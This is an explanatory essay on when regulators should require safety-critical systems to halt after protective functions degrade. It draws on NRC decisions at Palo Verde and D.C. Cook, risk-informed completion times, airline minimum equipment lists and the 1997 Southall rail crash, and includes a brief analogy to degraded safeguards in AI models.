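# When a regulator should require a safety-critical system to halt after its protective functions degrade

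## What are protective functions, and what can a regulator do when one degrades?

A protective function is something a system does to prevent accidents or limit the harm they cause, such as emergency cooling in a nuclear reactor or automatic braking on a train. When one weakens or fails while the system is in use, the regulator has to decide whether the system may keep running, for how long and under what conditions.

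The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced that decision in 2016. Early on 15 December, Unit 3 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona was at full power when workers started one of its two emergency diesel generators for a routine test. According to the NRC's special inspection report, *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), the engine had carried about half its rated load for ten minutes when a connecting rod broke and threw metal and oil onto the floor. The control room declared the generator inoperable (unable to perform its required protective function) within the same minute, but the reactor kept producing electricity.

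Its licence gave the owner, Arizona Public Service, ten days to fix the generator. The repair was going to take far longer, and the NRC later told a petitioner that the unit would have had to shut down without more time. The NRC extended the deadline twice. Randazzo (2017), in *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup*, reported that the unit ran for 57 days with the generator out of service, and that experts inside the NRC disagreed strongly over whether the agency should have allowed it.

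### Production and protection

The reactor could keep running because the diesel generator contributes nothing to its output. When a turbine fails, production stops and everyone knows at once, but protective equipment is mostly on standby. Lochbaum (2017), in *Palo Verde*, lists the power sources for the unit's own equipment: the unit's main generator while it runs, the grid when it does not, the emergency diesels if both are gone, and gas turbines that can supply any of the site's three reactors. Lochbaum then directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, and was the sharpest public critic of the NRC's decision. The diesels feed only emergency equipment that is idle on an ordinary day, such as the pumps that inject water into the reactor and the sprays inside the containment building.

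US reactor rules distinguish protective equipment from production equipment by its role in an accident. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors, equipment is legally "safety-related" if the plant relies on it during and after an accident to keep the cooling circuit intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a release of radiation. AI models also have protective functions, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or a second model that blocks them. These too can degrade while the model stays in use and answers ordinary questions as before.

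A system can therefore run normally for years without a working protective function, because normal operation doesn't use it. RadWaste Monitor reported that one of the emergency cooling systems for a reactor at the Diablo Canyon plant in California was inoperable for a long period, possibly from October 2014. Staff found out only through a scheduled test, because the fault had not shown up in the electricity output.

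### Layers, redundancy and shared causes

Designers of hazardous systems assume that some protections will fail, so they use several independent and redundant layers. This approach is called defence in depth, and the NRC's *Defense in depth* defines it as arranging the layers so that the plant never depends exclusively on one of them, however robust. At the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, both emergency diesel generators of one unit failed. One engine had reached its required speed in time, but a faulty switch read zero and the engine's own protection system shut it down. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Near Miss at Calvert Cliffs* explains that the fuel was not damaged because the ordinary electrical supply stayed live and ordinary equipment did the emergency equipment's job. Operators also managed to start another diesel generator.

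Redundancy means that more than one component performs the same function; the NRC (2016) gives the example of several pumps in place of one. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start 1 time in 100, and nothing links their failures. Both fail 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000. If one pump is removed for repair, the chance of having no pump in an emergency rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100, even though the plant's daily output is unchanged.

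That calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent, and often they are not. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists similar hardware, design, maintenance, operating practice and environment as factors that can make components fail together. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the shared factor was the environment. The diesel generators started as intended after an earthquake cut off the grid, but about 45 minutes later a tsunami flooded the rooms that housed them (Lochbaum 2017, *Nuclear Leaks*). Using two different kinds of machine helps, but it does not rule out common-cause failure. In 1998 the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps of one reactor, even though plants install both types partly to keep them from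 failing in the same way.

Suppose that in the two-pump example, 5 in every 100 failures of either pump come from something that disables both. Shared failures then happen 5 times in 10,000, coincidental ones add nearly 1 more, and the pair fails about 6 times in 10,000 instead of once. The shared cause matters more to a regulator after one pump has failed. Until someone finds out why it failed, the chance that the other pump will fail too is about 6 in 100, rather than the 1 in 100 given by the simple calculation, because whatever disabled the first pump may also disable the second.

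Real systems show a similar gap. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) analysed the emergency power systems of 93 US reactors. In 2024 their emergency generators failed to start 8 times in 3,828 attempts, or about 1 in 480. If this were the only way generators could be unavailable, and failures were independent, a plant that needs one generator out of two would have neither about 4 times in a million. In Ma's model, the average for such plants is about 9 in 10,000, some two hundred times higher. Shared causes account for part of the difference. Breakers and other electrical parts can also fail, and in 2024 generators were out of service for about 1.4 per cent of their reactors' operating hours.

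### Degraded, inoperable or unknown

Protective functions often fail only partially. A degraded function works less well than its design or its rules require, but it may still be able to do its job. If it can't, it is inoperable. The NRC training manual gives the example of a diesel generator whose room cooler has broken. The generator is degraded but still operable if analysis shows that the engine can do its job without the cooler at the current outside temperature. Sometimes nobody knows whether a function can still do its job.

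The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), the agency's guidance to its inspectors, classifies US reactor equipment as either operable or inoperable, with no category for uncertain cases. Equipment that fails a required test is inoperable without further analysis. Otherwise, once an operator has declared equipment operable, it is presumed to remain so until there is evidence, and not just a question or worry, of a real effect on its function.

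Equipment must be classed as either working or inoperable, even when its condition is uncertain. Under the older training manual, doubt counted against the company, which was to declare the equipment inoperable if any material fact was missing or unconfirmed. Under the 2019 guidance, the company should collect the missing information and then decide promptly, so doubtful equipment can more easily count as working in the meantime.

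The Palo Verde generator had been degraded for three years before it broke, without anyone suspecting it. Marks on the broken rod showed that a fatigue crack had started some months before November 2013 and grown a little each time the engine ran. The company examined the rod with ultrasound in October 2013, but the crack was still too small for the equipment to detect, and routine monitoring gave no warning afterwards. The generator was officially considered operable until 3:56 on the morning it broke, but no one knows whether it would have lasted through a real emergency in, say, the summer of 2016.

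### What the regulator can do

A regulator's mildest response is to ask for information. NRC staff held a conference call with Arizona Public Service five days after the failure and learned how the company planned to look for the cause and check its other generators.

A regulator can also accept compensatory measures, which are temporary steps that make up for a degraded function. At Palo Verde the company connected three portable diesel generators, brought in a diesel-driven pump to supply the steam generators, put extra people on shift and restricted work that might start a fire. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, told the commissioners' assistants that the company had also promised to do no optional maintenance on the remaining emergency generator. Such measures seldom match what they replace. According to an internal NRC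 dissent that Lochbaum obtained, the broken generator would have started and taken up its load in 40 seconds, whereas the manual substitutes needed at least 20 minutes. That delay matters most if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water quickly.

The regulator can also set a deadline for the repair, which keeps a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The NRC extended Palo Verde's deadline from 10 days to 21 and then to 62. During the repair, the regulator knowingly accepts less protection than the design calls for. A reactor must normally be able to survive a major pipe break and the loss of grid power together, even if one more component fails. With one generator out of service, it may not meet that requirement, and the rules suspend the requirement for the length of the repair. The NRC (2017), answering a letter of complaint from Lochbaum, called this a temporary relaxation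 and said the real question was how far to allow it.

A regulator can also take the stricter step of limiting operation itself, for example by holding a plant to reduced power or a train to a lower speed. A stricter step still is a halt, which is an enforced stop. Halting a US reactor often requires no new order, because the licence already contains operating limits, which are conditions that must hold for the plant to keep running. If equipment falls below such a limit, the company must shut down or take the remedial steps the licence allows, and the regulator can bring about a halt by refusing extra time. This happened at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan in 2015. A test wrecked a bearing in one of Unit 1's two emergency diesel generators, and the owner asked to keep the reactor running for up to 65 days with only the other generator available. NRC staff told the company they intended to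 refuse. The company withdrew the request, shut down the reactor on 1 June and restarted it on 29 July.

Last, the regulator can set conditions for restart, so that a repaired system must be shown to work before anyone relies on it again. Palo Verde's rebuilt diesel had to meet this kind of condition even though the reactor had never stopped. The company planned the tests that the manufacturer recommends for a new engine, and NRC inspectors checked the plan against the industry standard.

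The owners of Cook and Palo Verde had made much the same request and received opposite answers, and the NRC told Lochbaum why. Palo Verde's owner had identified the cause of the failure and ruled out the same fault in the other generators, and its risk estimate met the agency's criteria. Cook's owner had not identified the cause, could not exclude a common-cause failure, and had not shown that its risk model was technically acceptable. The NRC was sensible to consider these points, because they determine whether the surviving generator's chance of failure should be set at the 1 in 100 from the pump example or the 6 in 100.

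However, the Palo Verde answers were weaker than the letter suggests. The NRC granted the long extension on 4 January 2017, but according to the NRC's inspection report, the company did not discover until February that the crack was caused by a misaligned crankshaft housing, probably left over from a breakdown in 1986. According to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a review panel that the NRC set up after the internal dissents saw no discernible difference between the two plants' requests. The long extension did at least require the reactor to shut down if the cause turned out to threaten the other generator, a condition missing from the first extension. Staff could not give the panel a sufficient reason for leaving it out.

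### Two ways to be wrong, and who holds the evidence

When a protective function degrades, a regulator can err by halting a system that would have run safely, or by letting one run until it has the accident the function was meant to prevent. Everyone immediately sees the lost output and idle staff from a needless halt. A delay in halting usually does no harm, but in rare cases it is fatal.

Because these accidents are rare, outcomes are weak evidence of which decisions were right. An NRC analyst roughly estimated that, assuming a shared cause, the broken Palo Verde generator added about a 4 in a million chance of core damage over the 30 days before the test. Even if the true risk during the repair had been a thousand times that, the reactor would have avoided an accident more than 99 times in 100. Its 57 days without an accident therefore don't show that the NRC was right, and nobody can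 tell whether the eight-week shutdown at Cook prevented an accident.

The regulator must choose between these errors using evidence that comes largely from the operator, the company that runs the system and is responsible for its safety. The operator runs the tests, keeps the maintenance records and hires the engineers who take the broken machine apart. At US reactors, a senior operator on the company's shift crew first judges whether equipment is operable, and an NRC inspector who wants to challenge that judgement should bring technical evidence that is new or different from what the company has already assessed. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each plant, but its two-person special inspection team reached Palo Verde on 6 February, more than a month after the agency had granted the long extension. The review panel confirmed that NRC staff had not independently checked the company's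 risk figures before the first extension. It also faulted the company's risk model for assuming that no other safety equipment would be out for testing or maintenance, which made running on one generator look safer than it was.

The operator also has a reason to continue, since a halted plant earns nothing. Lochbaum accused the NRC of rushing its approvals through the Christmas holidays so that the unit could keep earning revenue. This motive doesn't prove that the operator acted in bad faith, and the inspectors at Palo Verde found no violations and judged the company's analysis of the failure sound. But an honest operator can also misjudge why a machine failed. When an engine of the same model broke a connecting rod at the South Texas Project in 2003, the owner blamed microscopic cracks that it presumed dated from manufacture. That engine's crankshaft housing was misaligned, and the measurements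 were on file, but nobody connected them with the failure until Palo Verde's engineers found the same fault in their own engine fourteen years later.

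## How long may a system run with a protective function out of service?

Regulators in several industries specify in advance which protective functions a system needs, how long it may run without each one, and what the operator must do when that time is up. When Palo Verde's generator broke, for example, the licence already allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it.

US reactor licences contain some of the most detailed rules on running with a protective function out of service, and some plants are now allowed to calculate a longer deadline from their own estimate of the risk. Airlines use a simpler list with four repair categories. In 1997, British train companies had a rule with no fixed deadline, and a train running without its warning system crashed at Southall, in west London, killing seven people.

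### From operating limit to shutdown

Every US power reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of limits that engineers derive from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC's training manual, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the limit is set at that pressure. The strictest limits are the safety limits, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

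The rules for broken equipment are more flexible. They start from an operating limit, which federal regulations define as the lowest level of equipment performance required for safe operation, and list the remedial steps a company may take before it has to shut down.

The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2020), a licence amendment for a plant in Pennsylvania, contains a typical case. One of Limerick's backup systems pumps a boron solution into the reactor to stop the nuclear reaction if the control rods fail to go in. The rule for it has five steps:

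1. The operating limit requires two working pumps while the reactor is running.
2. If one pump becomes inoperable, the plant enters a listed condition.
3. The condition carries a required action, which is to restore the pump.
4. The action has a completion time of 7 days, which the company may be able to extend by a calculation.
5. If the company misses the deadline, it must bring the reactor to hot shutdown within the next 12 hours. The nuclear reaction has then stopped, but the cooling water is still hot.

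If the whole system is inoperable, the completion time falls from 7 days to 8 hours, and the company can't extend it.

The shutdown has its own deadlines. In the NRC's standard example for plants, a company has 7 days to restore one failed subsystem. If it doesn't, it has 6 hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to cool it down, both counted from the end of the 7 days. If the subsystem fails at noon on the 1st of the month and stays broken, the reactor must be cold by the end of the 9th. If the company repairs the subsystem during the shutdown, it may cancel the shutdown and continue operating.

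Completion times vary widely by function. Limerick has two systems that shut off its recirculation pumps, which slows the nuclear reaction if the control rods have failed to stop it. If one system is out, the company has 72 hours to restore it, but if both are out, it has only an hour. According to the NRC, the fixed times came from operating experience, risk analysis and engineering judgement. A 7-day limit therefore doesn't mean that anyone has shown that running longer is dangerous.

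### Calculating a longer deadline

With a fixed completion time, the company usually gets the same 7 days whether the rest of the plant is working or several other systems are down for maintenance. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for approving changes to individual licences, describes an alternative called a risk-informed completion time. The method comes from NEI 06-09-A, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association.

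The original deadline remains as what the NRC calls the "front stop". To go beyond it, the company uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. It marks the failed equipment as out of service, along with anything else that is unavailable that day, and calculates how much the core damage frequency has risen. It then divides a fixed risk budget by that increase:

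allowed time = risk budget ÷ increase in core damage frequency

The budget is a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage. A second budget, ten times smaller, covers accidents that would release a lot of radiation early. The company must stay within both, and the total time may not exceed 30 days (the "back stop"), whatever the calculation gives.

Suppose a failed generator adds 1 in 10,000 per year to the core damage frequency. The budget then lasts a tenth of a year, or about 36 days, so the 30-day cap governs. Other increases give different results for equipment with a 7-day front stop, if the core damage budget is the tighter of the two:

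| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How long the budget lasts | Deadline that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 365 days | 30 days (cap) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36 days | 30 days (cap) |
| 2 in 10,000 | 18 days | 18 days (calculation) |
| 1 in 1,000 | under 4 days | 7 days (front stop) |

In the last case the calculation gives the company no extra time, but it still has the original 7 days, during which the plant would accumulate nearly twice the risk the budget allows. The method can lengthen a deadline but doesn't shorten one, although a separate maintenance rule requires companies to assess and manage the added risk of maintenance work.

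The company must recalculate the deadline when the plant's condition worsens. It does this before planned work, and after an unexpected failure it has 12 hours, or the fixed completion time if that is shorter. Suppose a cooling pump also fails on day 20 of the generator repair, and the two faults together add 5 in 10,000 per year to the risk. The first 20 days have used about 5.5 millionths of a budget of 10 millionths. The remaining 4.5 millionths will last just over 3 days at the new rate, so the deadline moves from day 30 to day 23. Under the fixed rules, each fault would normally have its own deadline, and the pump's failure need not bring the generator's deadline any closer.

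The method also requires the company to take compensatory measures, such as postponing other risky work, if it expects to use more than a tenth of the budget. In the generator example, it would reach that point in less than 4 days. The company may not deliberately put the plant into a state where the core damage frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year. All its extensions together must add less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, so a plant that used the whole budget once a year would be at the limit.

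### How far to trust the calculation

The answer depends heavily on whether the surviving equipment might have the same fault. In the two-pump example, the second pump's chance of failure was 1 in 100 if the faults were independent and about 6 in 100 if the cause was still unknown. If a plant's added risk rises in the same proportion, having the generator out of service adds 6 in 10,000 per year instead of 1 in 10,000. The risk budget then allows 6 days instead of 36, so a company with a 7-day front stop gets no extension.

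The NRC's rules address this only in part. If a company hasn't finished checking other equipment for the same fault when the front stop arrives, it can either put the higher chance of a shared failure into the calculation or take extra measures to protect the equipment that still works. If it chooses the extra measures, it can keep a deadline calculated as if the surviving generator were no more likely to fail than before. The measures may well help, but the company doesn't have to show that they make up for a sixfold difference.

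The 30-day cap is useful because it doesn't depend on the risk model. A company that has underestimated the risk tenfold still has to fix the equipment or stop within 30 days.

The company runs the calculation itself, so the NRC exercises control mainly by approving the model and methods beforehand. Under the 2018 version of the programme, a company needed the agency's approval before using a risk method outside those already accepted. Under the NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* for a later revision, a company could use a newly developed method without waiting for the agency to act, once peer reviewers had found the method technically acceptable and the company had resolved their findings and sent the NRC a report. This would save the regulator work, but a change of method can alter many future deadlines at once, and it is likely to attract far less attention than a request to keep one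 reactor running with a broken generator.

### When the whole function is gone

A company may calculate an extension only while the protective system can still do its job. Many protective systems have two trains, which are separate sets of equipment that can each perform the function. If one train fails, the company may calculate an extension, but if both fail, it must meet the original short deadline or shut down.

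The industry had wanted to use calculated deadlines more widely. Under an earlier version of the programme, which the NRC announced in March 2012, a company could sometimes use one even when every train was inoperable. It couldn't take them all out of service on purpose. But if the failures were unexpected and at least one train was "PRA functional", a calculated deadline could replace the usual one, which was one hour in the standard example. A train is PRA functional if it doesn't meet the licence's definition of operable but can still do enough to count in the risk model.

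There is a reasonable case for allowing more time when two trains are inoperable but still partly work. A pump that delivers slightly less water than its specification requires may count as inoperable, yet it might cope with nearly every accident that could realistically happen. Shutting down within hours because two such pumps fall short may gain little. The current programme accepts similar reasoning when only one train has failed. The company may count whatever the inoperable train can still do, and so get more time before it must shut down.

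In November 2016 the NRC told the industry it had concerns and suspended its approval. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Response to NRC Questions on TSTF-505-A*, a draft letter from the reactor owners' joint body on these rules, records that most of the objections were about systems with all trains inoperable. The owners offered to remove those cases and pursue them separately. The proposed deletions covered five reactor designs and ranged from emergency core cooling to control-room air conditioning. The NRC approved the revised programme without those cases in November 2018.

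The restriction is a sensible default. Without at least one train that meets its requirements, the case for running depends on a model's estimate of how substandard equipment would perform in an accident.

### Waiving the deadline

The NRC can still relax a deadline after something has failed, for example by amending the licence, as it did twice at Palo Verde. *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), the NRC's guide on such changes, distinguishes temporary extensions like these from permanent ones.

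The other way to allow more time is enforcement discretion. The deadline stays in the licence and the company breaks it, but the agency agrees in advance not to enforce it for a limited time. The NRC reserves this for cases where there is no time to process a licence amendment and where compliance would force a shutdown or other change at the plant that adds risk without a matching gain in safety. It can also use discretion in severe weather, when the public may need the electricity. The company usually makes its case by telephone and follows up in writing. It has to explain what failed, why it needs the extra time and what compensatory measures it will take. The NRC can still penalise the company for whatever caused the problem, such as poor maintenance.

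Some flexibility of this kind is hard to avoid, since no single deadline suits every failure. But it brings back the bargaining that fixed deadlines were meant to prevent, when time is short and the company holds most of the evidence. A waiver or amendment can also exceed limits that bind the company, such as the 30-day cap on deadlines it calculates for itself. Under that cap alone, Palo Verde Unit 3 would have had to begin shutting down after 30 days, on 14 January 2017, but with the NRC's amendments it ran for 57 days.

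### The aircraft version

Airliners often fly with some equipment out of order. For each type of aircraft, the regulator approves a master list of equipment that may be out of order at take-off, with the conditions for flying without it. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the regulator approves that too. If a thrust reverser fails, for example, mechanics may have to lock it shut, and the crew may have to plan the landing without it.

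Each item also has a repair category. In the US system, category B items need repair within 3 calendar days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, not counting the day the crew or mechanics recorded the fault. Category A items each have their own deadline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise an airline to extend category B and C deadlines itself, provided the airline reports each extension.

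These lists work much like completion times, but they are stricter about omissions. Any equipment that affects the aircraft's airworthiness and isn't on the list must work before the aircraft may take off, unless the airline gets special permission. This strict default is easier to accept in aviation than at a reactor. The list applies before departure, when keeping the aircraft on the ground adds little danger, whereas a reactor is usually at full power when its equipment fails.

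### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed passenger train from Swansea to London hit a freight train crossing its path at Southall, killing seven people and injuring 139. The passenger train belonged to Great Western Trains, and its Automatic Warning System was switched off.

The warning system sounds a bell in the cab when the train approaches a green signal and a horn when it approaches a caution or stop signal. If the driver doesn't acknowledge the horn within a few seconds, the brakes come on. Staff had reported a fault in the system the day before the crash. Mechanics tested it overnight, found nothing wrong and passed the train for service. In the morning the fault came back and kept the brakes from releasing, so the driver, James Tunnock, isolated the system at 6 a.m. to get the train moving. Larry Harrison took over as driver at Cardiff. He passed two caution signals without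 slowing down and braked only when he saw the red one, too late to stop. By then the train had been in use for about seven hours without its warning system.

The rules did not forbid this outright. Tunnock should have told the signaller so that Railtrack, which owned the track and signals, could take extra precautions, but he didn't. The train company was also expected to withdraw the train at a suitable place, but the rule set no limit in hours or miles, and withdrawing a train can mean cancelling a service. A US reactor operator in the same position would have had a deadline and a required action.

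The train also carried a more powerful system, Automatic Train Protection, which can apply the brakes itself if a driver fails to slow for a signal. It was off too, because Harrison wasn't qualified to use it.

According to The Irish Times' *Rail system and driver both blamed*, John Uff's public inquiry found that Harrison's "unexplained inattention" was the primary cause, but it ranked failures by Great Western Trains and Railtrack "equally in their potency". Great Western had not repaired the warning system or reacted properly when a driver isolated it, and Railtrack had no rule against running a high-speed train normally without it.

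The inquiry's findings came more than two years after the crash. Prosecutors had charged Harrison and Great Western Trains with manslaughter, and according to The National Archives, those charges ended only in July 1999. The company pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence and was fined £1.5 million. The inquiry's main hearing opened on 20 September 1999, two years after the crash. Fifteen days later, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles along the same line, after one passed a red signal. Uff's report, published in February 2000, made 93 recommendations. A joint inquiry then examined train protection in light of both crashes.

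The railway tightened its rules, and a train may no longer start a journey with the warning system isolated in the leading cab. If the warning system fails during a journey, the company must follow a prewritten plan for where the train leaves service and how it gets there safely. Great Western's successor also required its trains to run with Automatic Train Protection switched on, and to leave service if the equipment was faulty. Regulations made in 1999 required train protection equipment across the network by 2004.

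A working warning system might not have prevented the crash, since a driver can acknowledge the horn out of habit and carry on. But the horn would have sounded at both caution signals, and it is meant to alert inattentive drivers.

### What preset limits do well, and what they miss

Preset limits take effect quickly. At Palo Verde the ten-day clock started as soon as the control room declared the generator inoperable, without an investigation or an order from the NRC. Preset limits also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. When the time runs out, the company has to fix the equipment, persuade the regulator to allow more time, or stop, and the regulator doesn't need to prove that the reactor is dangerous. At Southall nobody faced such a requirement. Staff had to decide when it was suitable to withdraw a train full of passengers, and nobody withdrew it for seven hours.

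Time limits set in advance work less well for faults that nobody listed. US reactor specifications cover only equipment that meets certain criteria, such as being part of the main response to an accident or having proved important in operating experience. For instance, fire suppression systems used to have operating limits under the standard specifications, but plants now control them through other procedures.

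LCO 3.0.3 is a catch-all rule for listed equipment in an unforeseen state. It applies when a company can't meet a limit or its required actions, or when it has to act and the specifications give no guidance. The company then has one hour to start preparing an orderly shutdown. In a report to the NRC, owners of boiling-water reactors proposed replacing that response for selected losses of function with a deadline of one day or seven days, depending on the plant's core damage frequency, so that they could evaluate the problem properly before stopping. The longer deadline may be reasonable for a loss they have analysed in advance, but it would be a poor rule for an unexpected one, because nobody yet knows how risky it is to keep the plant running.

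A preset time limit also doesn't start until someone finds the fault. The emergency cooling system at Diablo Canyon was possibly inoperable for years, and Palo Verde's cracked rod was getting worse for three, but neither plant had a repair deadline because neither had recorded a fault. Scheduled tests are meant to find such faults sooner. How well they work depends on how often the company runs them and whether they would reveal the fault.

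Several small faults may also be unacceptable together even when each is acceptable alone. Items on airlines' minimum equipment lists are assessed largely one by one, and the airline and crew have to consider how they interact. Risk-informed completion times account for combinations better, as long as the risk model includes the faults and the connection between them.

Rule writers can also set limits for particular combinations of unavailable equipment. One of Limerick's emergency systems lowers the pressure in the reactor so that low-pressure pumps can inject water. If part of the equipment that triggers it fails, the company has 7 days to repair it if two other systems that can inject water at high pressure are both working, and 72 hours if not. The train at Southall was running with its warning system isolated and its automatic protection switched off, and no rule made the use of one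 depend on the state of the other. If the company had been allowed to run without the warning system only when the automatic protection was on, the train would have needed a driver qualified to use that protection, or it would have had to leave service.

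## When is stopping more dangerous than continuing?

When the deadline for repairing a US reactor's safety equipment passes, the licence usually requires the company to shut the reactor down, because a stopped reactor is usually safer than a running one. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, and the plant has to remove this decay heat. If the broken equipment is part of the cooling system, shutting down may create a need for that equipment.

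A shutdown also disturbs a plant that was running steadily. Mankamo, Kim and colleagues, in *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures*, give the example of a hidden fault in the equipment that regulates feedwater, the water a plant boils to make steam. The fault may do no harm at full power, then trip the pumps when operators reduce the flow. Disconnecting abruptly from the grid can also cut off the plant's outside power supply. The problem also arises outside reactors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, argues that a restricted state may be safe in itself, but moving into it still needs its own protection.

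### Generic Issue 59

On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina was at half power when it lost both of its high-pressure injection pumps. Olshinski (1982), in *Loss of High Head Injection Capability at McGuire Unit I*, blamed hydrogen gas in the line that fed them. Besides losing pumps it would need to respond to an accident, the plant lost its means of topping up the coolant and of adding boron in an emergency, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 82-19* (1982). A reactor of this type needs both as it cools, because the water shrinks and the colder water makes the nuclear reaction harder to hold down. The licence nevertheless required a fairly rapid shutdown.

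Olshinski, an official in the NRC's Atlanta office, asked headquarters to reconsider the rule. The agency took up the question as Generic Issue 59, examining whether a forced shutdown could leave an otherwise normal plant less safe and whether some plants should stay in hot shutdown instead of cooling down fully.

Analysts at Pacific Northwest Laboratory considered a simplified case in which a boiling-water reactor had lost both of its high-pressure systems for injecting water. They compared the chance of also losing ordinary feedwater if the reactor kept running during the repair with the chance if it shut down. Plants at power lost feedwater 0.58 times a year, which gives a chance of 0.0016 over a one-day repair. The analysts put the chance during a shutdown at 0.0025, so it was safer to keep running for a one-day repair. The two options were almost equally risky for a repair of a day and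 a half, and shutting down was safer for a two-day repair, when the chance at power reached 0.0032.

The 0.0025 chance that a shutdown would cut off the feedwater completely was a rough guess. Industry data showed 0.07 feedwater disturbances per reactor-year during startups and shutdowns. The analysts assumed 12 shutdowns a year, or about 0.006 disturbances per shutdown, and rounded this up to 0.01. They then assumed that half of the disturbances happened during shutdown rather than startup, and that half of those cut off the feedwater completely. Without the rounding, the chance is 0.0015, and shutting down comes out slightly safer even for a one-day repair.

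The NRC never settled whether stopping or continuing was safer in general. By the time it assessed the issue, a new rule allowed companies to depart from their licence conditions in an emergency, and the agency decided that this dealt with most of the safety problem. It passed the rest to a project on improving technical specifications, and in 2011 it confirmed that the generic issues programme would take no further action. The emergency rule is flexible, but the company must make a close judgement during a crisis. The NRC also doubted that a longer deadline would help a plant in McGuire's position. The pumps may still be broken when the plant eventually has to stop.

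### Comparing the two risks

Finnish engineers later developed a fuller method while reviewing repair deadlines at a plant run by the utility TVO. Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, applied it to a US reactor for the NRC. In simplified form, it compares two sums:

risk of continuing = daily risk at power × repair time

risk of stopping = risk of the shutdown itself + (daily risk while shut down × repair time)

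Risk here means the chance of core damage while the equipment is still broken. Shutting down adds a one-time risk at the start, when operators are changing the state of the plant and decay heat is highest. After that, the daily risk usually falls, because the fuel gives off less heat and the staff have longer to recover if something else fails.

Suppose a fault brings a 1 in a million chance of core damage for each day at power, and 0.2 in a million for each day shut down. The shutdown itself adds 2 in a million. In millionths, the totals are:

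| Repair time | Continue | Stop at once | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | Continue |
| 7 days | 7 | 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 | Stop |

The rows differ only in repair time, so repair time determines which option is safer. The two options are equally dangerous when the repair takes 2 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 2.5 days.

That break-even point depends on how much safer the plant is when stopped. If the broken equipment is needed to cool a stopped reactor, the daily risk while shut down might be 0.9 in a million instead of 0.2. Break-even then moves to 20 days, and continuing has the lower risk even for the seven-day repair. If the plant is no safer stopped than running, continuing has the lower risk however long the repair takes.

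In the same example, a fixed repair deadline can lead to more risk than stopping at once. Suppose the company has three days to finish the seven-day repair, uses them all and then shuts down. It accumulates a risk of 3 millionths at power, 2 during the shutdown and 0.8 over the last four days of the repair, for a total of 5.8. Stopping at once would have kept the total to 3.4. For this reason, Mankamo and colleagues recommend using the early part of the allowed time to find out how long the repair will take. If it will clearly take too long, the company should shut down then instead of waiting for the deadline.

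### What the method found at real plants

The 1993 study covered Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. It looked at the system that removes decay heat and the service water that cools this system and other emergency equipment, including the diesel generators.

| Failed equipment at Grand Gulf | Core damage frequency at power, compared with normal | Repair time at which stopping becomes safer |
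|---|---|---|
| One of two heat-removal trains | 1.1 times | about 2 days |
| Both heat-removal trains | 1.7 times | about 6 days |
| One of three service-water trains | 7 times | about 3 days |
| Two of three service-water trains | 160 times | about 3 days |
| All three service-water trains | 3,600 times | about 14 days |

The study assumed an average repair of 12 hours, so continuing usually had the lower risk. But that risk could still be far too high. With all three service-water trains out, running for 14 days would carry about a 1 in 3,500 chance of core damage. In about 12 hours, the plant would reach the 1 in 100,000 risk limit that companies now apply to calculated deadlines. The long break-even time in that row means that stopping is also very dangerous, and it does not justify taking two weeks over the repair.

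Mankamo and colleagues proposed a two-day limit when two or three service-water trains had failed. If staff judged after the first day that they could not restore one train by the end of the second, they were to begin the shutdown immediately. The study also recommended testing the surviving trains when one failed and the repair would take more than a day. The researchers estimated a nearly 10 per cent chance that these tests would find at least one more failure. Without the tests, the estimated risk of continuing to run was about ten times higher than if both surviving trains had passed.

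The strongest numerical evidence that stopping can be more dangerous than continuing comes from failures of auxiliary feedwater systems. In a pressurised-water reactor, this system supplies water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor, when the main feedwater is lost. A paper by Mankamo and colleagues compared the risks at three operating reactors and one newer design. It found that shutting down was about 4 to 300 times as risky as continuing to operate during a 24-hour repair. The lowest ratios, from 4 to 8, were for Surry in Virginia, which depends less on the auxiliary pumps because it normally uses its main feedwater to remove heat after a shutdown. If all three auxiliary pumps failed, the licences of two of the operating plants already required immediate repair rather than shutdown, while Surry's required immediate shutdown.

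These results justify running for a short time while a repair is attempted, but not for however long the repair takes. The paper recommends an early, controlled shutdown when nobody can restore a pump quickly.

### Choosing where to stop

Most older US licences required a reactor with an unrepaired fault to go into cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 200°F (93°C). According to the NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2007), the rules were based on the belief that this was the safest condition, which the agency and the industry recognised was wrong in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

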